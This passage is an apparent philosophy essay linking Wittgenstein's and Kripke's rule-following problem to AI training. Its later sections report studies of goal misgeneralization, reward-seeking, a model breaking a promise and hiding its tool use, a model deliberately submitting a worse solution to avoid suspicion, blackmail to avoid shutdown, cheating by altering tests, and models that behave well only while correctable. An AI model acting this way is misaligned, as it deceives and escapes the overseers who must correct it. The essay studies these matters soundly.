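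This is a good reply to the worry about "quame", but regularity alone still gives the wrong result in some cases. A new tax clerk may have worked only on incomes below the threshold for a higher rate. The most regular way to continue his calculations is to apply the lower rate to everyone, but he means the schedule that includes the higher rate. Shaw can answer that the clerk's training and dispositions count too, since he does not claim that regularity is sufficient by itself. But then Shaw cannot exclude the pupil's rule just because it is less regular, since the pupil's dispositions also count.

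### Meaning as a fact of its own kind

All these proposals explain meaning in terms of something else. John McDowell, in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984), thinks that no such explanation is needed. He argues that the paradox in section 201 arises only if we assume that understanding an expression always involves interpreting it. On that assumption, whatever the teacher has in mind is like a row of marks, and nothing accords with it until someone interprets it. McDowell holds instead that the teacher can simply have the thought of adding two in mind, and that after 1000 only 1002 accords with it.

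Ginsborg explains how McDowell applies this to the pupil. Someone who saw only the written numerals, and took no part in practices such as counting by twos, could not tell which rule the writer was following. McDowell calls this outsider's view "sideways-on" and takes the example to show that knowledge of meaning need not start from it. People who share the practice can often just see that someone is adding two. They can also be mistaken, since a teacher who watched this pupil up to 1000 would have thought he was adding two.

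Kripke called it "desperate" to suggest that meaning addition is a primitive state, unlike a sensation or a disposition. He complained that this leaves the state's nature "completely mysterious", and he could not see how a finite state in a finite mind could determine what is correct in endlessly many cases. Colin McGinn answered that intentions are no less remarkable, since a person who intends to go to Australia at Christmas usually knows this without inference. Crispin Wright thought this only moved the problem, because we still need to explain how someone can know his state of mind immediately and with authority when it also depends on what he goes on to do in situations he has not considered.

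Miller defends primitive states in his 2024 book. On his view, to understand an expression is to intend to use one's ability with it in accordance with a standard of correctness. The teacher's intention concerns adding two rather than the pupil's rule, and this is a primitive fact about him. Miller also argues that the teacher, having been trained in a custom, gets from the rule to 1002 directly, without inference. If he had to infer it, he would need a rule of inference, then another inference to apply that rule, and so on without end. Training almost always succeeds with human beings because they share certain natural reactions, and the pupil is an exception because he lacks them.

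So 1002 is right because the teacher meant the add-2 rule, much as the objector says in section 186. Miller adds an account of how people come to have such intentions and act on them, but does not explain what makes an intention concern one rule rather than another. This gap may be acceptable, since failing to explain meaning in other terms does not prove that meaning does not exist. But because of the gap, Kripke's charge of mystery still has some force.

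### Fitting what came before

Ginsborg thinks McDowell misdescribes the pupil's situation. McDowell starts with someone who already understands "Add 2" and acts on that understanding, but Wittgenstein writes about a child who is still learning. In sections 143 to 145, the pupil copies and continues numerals before he has met any expression such as "+1", so he cannot be applying his understanding of such an expression. It is also implausible that he has already grasped the rule without words, because children come to grasp such rules by learning to continue series. Ginsborg points out that a one-year-old can learn a clapping game, another of Wittgenstein's examples, without having any concept of clapping.

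Ginsborg also asks why Wittgenstein chose a series. If he had only wanted an example of applying a rule repeatedly, the pupil could have doubled 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which gives the same numbers. In doubling, each answer depends only on the number the pupil is given, whereas in writing the "+2" series he continues from what he wrote before. According to Ginsborg, 1004 is wrong because it does not fit the preceding numbers, and she thinks a learner can recognise this without first knowing which rule they illustrate. She calls this kind of correctness primitive normativity. If Ginsborg is right, Kripke's sceptic cannot undermine the speaker's confidence in 125 by suggesting that the speaker meant quaddition, because 125 fits the speaker's earlier answers whatever the speaker meant.

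Ginsborg argues that the child need not be following even the rule "do the same as before", because children learn the word "same" from examples too. They match colours and continue patterns, and then have to use the word in new cases. To learn what "same" means, a child must already have a sense of which new uses are appropriate, so that sense cannot depend on a rule about doing the same.

This account of how children learn is convincing and fits the sections that lead up to the example, but it may not answer the sceptic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a pattern of appropriate responses, like a pattern of actual ones, is compatible with more than one interpretation. Every step that anyone will ever find fitting in the "+2" series accords with both the add-2 rule and the long-numeral rule. Ginsborg could say that fit extends to steps nobody will ever consider, but fit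 would then be as unexplained as Miller's primitive intentions. If she used dispositions to extend it, Kripke's objections to dispositions would apply again.

In her answer to Kripke, Ginsborg holds that the correct uses of an expression are those the speaker is disposed to regard as appropriate. But 1004 seems as appropriate to the pupil as 1002 does to the teacher, so by that standard 1004 is correct for the pupil. To say that he has gone wrong, Ginsborg needs a standard that does not depend on what seems appropriate to him.

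## Can a trained AI system go on like the pupil?

People who train AI systems face a version of the teacher's problem. They give a neural network many examples and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output for each input, until its outputs score well. The training examples correspond to the pupil's steps up to 1000, the situations the network meets later to the steps beyond, and the function it has learned, or the goal it pursues, to the rule. Two functions can score equally well on every training example and still give different outputs in a new situation, just as the add-2 rule and the pupil's rule give different numbers after 1000.

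Put this way, the comparison concerns underdetermination, specifically what engineers can infer from a good training score. It does not address Kripke's question about meaning.

### Why 500 correct steps leave the odds unchanged

Bayes' rule states how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses. Let A be the hypothesis that the pupil follows the add-2 rule, B the hypothesis that he follows the pupil's rule, and D the numbers he has written. Then

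P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last fraction gives the odds before the lesson. The fraction in square brackets before it compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the numbers. Up to 1000 they predict the same numbers, so this fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A teacher who began by thinking the add-2 rule 999 times as likely as the pupil's rule should still think so after 500 correct steps. He can be more confident of both rules than he was at the start, because the steps eliminate others, such as one that adds 4 from 100 onwards.

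The odds change fast after 1000. Suppose a pupil following either rule would write the other rule's number by mistake once in a thousand steps. Then 1004 is 999 times as probable on the pupil's rule as on the other, which makes the odds even. When he writes 1008, the odds become 999 to 1 in favour of the pupil's rule.

The teacher's starting odds come from what he knows about children and arithmetic. A learner also needs something that makes it favour one continuation when its examples permit several, and this is called its inductive bias. In a neural network, the bias depends on the network's design, the form of its inputs and the procedure that adjusts its parameters. It also depends on chance, as Shah, Varma and colleagues noted in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), because training usually starts from random parameters. Wittgenstein's pupil has an unusual inductive bias, so he would find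 it natural to write 1004 after 1000 even if he had worked through the same exercises as an ordinary child.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to add numbers of up to 20 digits and then tested it on numbers of 23 and 24 digits. After ordinary training it got none of these longer sums right. When they gave it a label for each digit's column, so that units lined up with units and tens with tens, it got 34% right. The labels contain no instructions for adding or carrying. They also raised its score on sums of the trained lengths, from 76% to 92%, but the gain on the longer sums was larger.

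### An agent that follows the wrong leader

A system that fails in a new situation may simply break down, like a pupil who starts writing numbers at random. In goal misgeneralization, the system remains competent but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training, even though the feedback it received there was correct. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the system be capable of doing what its designers intended in the new situation, but behave in a way that fits some other goal.

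Their main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. In a simulated three-dimensional world, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. It received a positive reward for visiting the right sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one. An expert bot in the same world always visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

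The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it just as skilfully and kept collecting negative rewards, even though its input included its past rewards. Standing still would have earned it about zero. Throughout training, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow your partner" had meant taking the same route, and the agent went on in accordance with the second. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They did not count this as goal misgeneralization, since the agent no longer did anything competently.

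Another of their agents diverged at a definite point, as the pupil does at 1000. It collected apples in a grid patrolled by monsters and could pick up shields for protection. Its training episodes lasted only 25 steps, so monsters were nearly always still present. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem, because its training had included situations without monsters.

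A language model also went on like the pupil when it learned from examples in its prompt. Researchers gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns before working out an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?", as if the examples had illustrated a rule to ask at least one question first.

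### Pleasing the grader

These systems were far weaker than the language models of 2026, and a longer or more varied lesson could in principle have separated the two goals. It is much harder to distinguish in this way between a pupil who adds 2 and one who writes whatever number he expects the teacher to mark as correct. The second pupil's answers match the add-2 rule at every step that the teacher checks and marks correctly, however far the tests go. They differ from it only where the teacher makes a mistake or is not looking.

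Developers now train language models extensively by reinforcement learning, with an automated grader scoring the models' outputs. A model might therefore learn to do what the grader rewards, whether or not its users or developers want it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), they tried to measure it in OpenAI's model o3, using versions saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training.

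They needed cases in which the two goals call for different behaviour. Simply telling the model what the grader rewards is unreliable, because it may disbelieve the statement or treat it as a test. So they wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles, style guides and academic papers, and trained the model further on them. One copy of the model was trained on documents describing a grader that rewards single quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer double ones. For a second copy, these preferences were swapped. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should use single quotation marks and the second should use double ones.

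The opposition between grader and users is essential to the design. In early trials the documents described only one party's preference, and models sometimes inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. A shift towards the grader's style could then have been an attempt to please the users. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post about the same work, the measure is the difference

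rate of a style when the grader rewards it and the other party opposes it − rate of that style when the preferences are reversed

so a positive number means that the model sides with the grader.

Across 14 coding tests, this difference tended to increase as training went on. It changed much less when the documents set users against developers, or either of them against an invented European law. Later versions of o3 had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to any authority the documents described.

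The researchers then tested honesty instead of punctuation. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor never to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. When the documents stated that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, a late version broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%. A separate comparison used a model that another group had trained on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat by altering the tests. On one point of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in this model and 33 in the original model.

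This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen the rival goal, although it comes from a single training run of one model family and mostly from short programming tasks. The extra documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The method matters as much as the result for the comparison with the pupil. The earlier scores could not separate the two goals, so the researchers constructed situations in which the goals would lead to different behaviour, as if the teacher had found a way to see what the pupil would write after 1000 while he was still at 500.

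### Teaching reasons

In *Philosophical Investigations*, the teacher fails to correct the pupil by giving him more examples or repeating the explanations. Anthropic's researchers met a milder version of this difficulty when they tried to stop the company's model Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaves well reduced misbehaviour in tests only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the values behind the good behaviour, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

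They got a further improvement by training on conversations that looked much less like the tests, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. About 3 million tokens of this material (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as 85 million tokens of cases resembling the tests, which had reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's statement of how Claude should behave, misbehaviour was 19%.

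So training with reasons generalized better than training on cases alone, at least for this model and these tests, though the answers that gave reasons may also have differed in other ways. A model can still misapply a reason in a new case, as the pupil misapplied the teacher's explanations. Reasons probably helped Claude because it had already learned from a huge amount of human writing how people apply them. Kutasov and colleagues also think that a model falls back on what it learned from that writing when its safety training does not cover a situation. This seems to have made the model behave worse in the dilemmas, since the writing includes many stories about AIs that behave badly.

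### Slips in long addition

A wrong answer in a new situation doesn't always come from a wrong rule. Barman and colleagues gave several language models an explicit procedure for adding two numbers column by column and asked them to write down every intermediate state. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right when the numbers had 5 digits and 39 of 100 when they had 35. Only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the procedure. For 55900 + 40560, for instance, the model gave the correct answer, 96460, though its record had a zero for every digit of the sum. The model's correct five-digit answers accorded with the rule of addition, but it usually wasn't following the procedure it had been given.

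The researchers present such results as a case of Kripke's problem. They say that a model that has learned only regularities in its training examples should fail on longer numbers, "as the plus/quus problem predicts". But Kripke's argument doesn't predict failure, because the sceptic could question what a speaker means by "+" even if every answer she ever gave was correct.

Qwen3-32B's decline is also doubtful evidence that it had learned a different function. Suppose a system adds by the right method but has the same small chance of a slip at each digit. If it gets 90% of five-digit sums right, it should get 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of 35-digit sums right, which is not far above Qwen3-32B's 39%. Llama-3.1-70B fell more steeply, from 82% to zero, where the same calculation gives 25%, but even that could be due to trouble keeping track of long numbers. Showing that a model follows another rule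 would require errors with a pattern, such as the pupil's adding four each time after 1000.

These are also open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they are not the strongest of 2026. The researchers switched off the Qwen models' "thinking", the extended reasoning they can produce before answering. The results give a reason not to infer a model's method from its correct answers, but they do not show how well the best current systems add.

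### Does it follow that alignment is impossible?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a much stronger conclusion from underdetermination. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), a Scientific American opinion article based on his paper in *AI & Society*, he argues that nobody can reliably align a large language model, that is, make it behave in line with human values. He compares two functions. One is "tell humans the truth". The other is to tell humans the truth until gaining power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. All evidence from before that date fits both. The date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one, just as the time t in the definition of "grue" can be set later.

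According to Arvan, a language model could have learned any of infinitely many functions, and any set of tests covers a tiny part of the situations it might meet. No test has shown how a model behaves when it really has power over humanity. He thinks studying the model's internal workings does not help, because this too yields only finite evidence. He concludes that researchers cannot know whether a model has learned a misaligned version of its goals until it misbehaves.

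He is right that infinitely many misaligned functions fit any test results, but it doesn't follow that we can never reasonably rely on an aligned one, because infinitely many alternatives can share a small total probability. If the aligned function starts with a probability of 99%, the first alternative could have 0.5%, the next 0.25%, and so on, halving each time, for a total of 1%. Evidence that fits all of these functions, including the aligned one, doesn't change these probabilities.

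The argument would also count against relying on things that people have good reason to trust. The record of any bridge that has carried traffic safely fits the hypothesis that it will collapse under the same load next Tuesday. People still have good reason to cross it, because they know something about steel and nothing about it suggests a change on Tuesday. Arvan recommends dealing with AI as societies deal with people, through policing, military power and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But the evidence that people respond to such practices is also finite, and it fits the hypothesis that they will stop responding tomorrow. If infinitely many alternative hypotheses made reliance unreasonable, it would be unreasonable to rely on his remedy too.

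A better argument is close to his. Engineers understand steel much better than they understand the inductive biases of large neural networks, so they have less right to start from 99%. Some of the alternatives are also far less arbitrary than a change at midnight. Training can reward a model for producing answers its grader rates highly, and a model that pursued some other goal could have a reason to behave well for as long as people were able to correct it. Gaining power would then be the sort of change that alters its behaviour. And if a model can detect tests, as Arvan points out, its behaviour in them may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. This doesn't make alignment impossible, but it does mean that good test results alone are weak evidence of how a system will behave when nobody can correct it, and that engineers need some independent reason to think that training favours the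 goal they intended.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Engineers can look for such a reason in ways the teacher can't. They can copy a system and place each copy in a different situation. Højmark and colleagues made 36 altered copies of every version of o3 for their tests of coding style. They also cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, which found signs that the model was attending to grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although it never mentioned grading in those episodes. Two functions that have given identical outputs so far can differ inside the network. For example, a model that will lie after a certain date needs some mechanism that responds to the date. That mechanism exists before the date arrives, though researchers may fail to find it. If they find it, they can retrain the model, whereas the teacher can only keep drilling the pupil.

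The teacher is better off in another respect, because the pupil thinks he is doing what he was asked and has nothing to hide. He writes 1004 in front of the teacher and openly defends it, so the teacher discovers the misunderstanding at the first step where it makes a difference. A model's departure from what its developers want may be much harder to notice. In one transcript from the promise test, a late version of o3 promised never to use the editing tool, used it, and did not tell the user. Højmark and colleagues also report a case from Anthropic's testing in which a model that had gained access to the correct answers deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

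This research doesn't answer Kripke either. Under the definition of goal misgeneralization that Shah and colleagues use, a system only has to behave in a way that fits a goal. It doesn't have to represent the goal or want anything. The "mis-" means that the goal isn't the one the designers intended. Engineers who could predict everything a system will do would know enough to decide whether to use it. Kripke's sceptic would accept all their predictions and still ask what makes it true that the system, or the designers, meant one rule and not another. Even if he is right that no fact settles this, the predictions are just as reliable.
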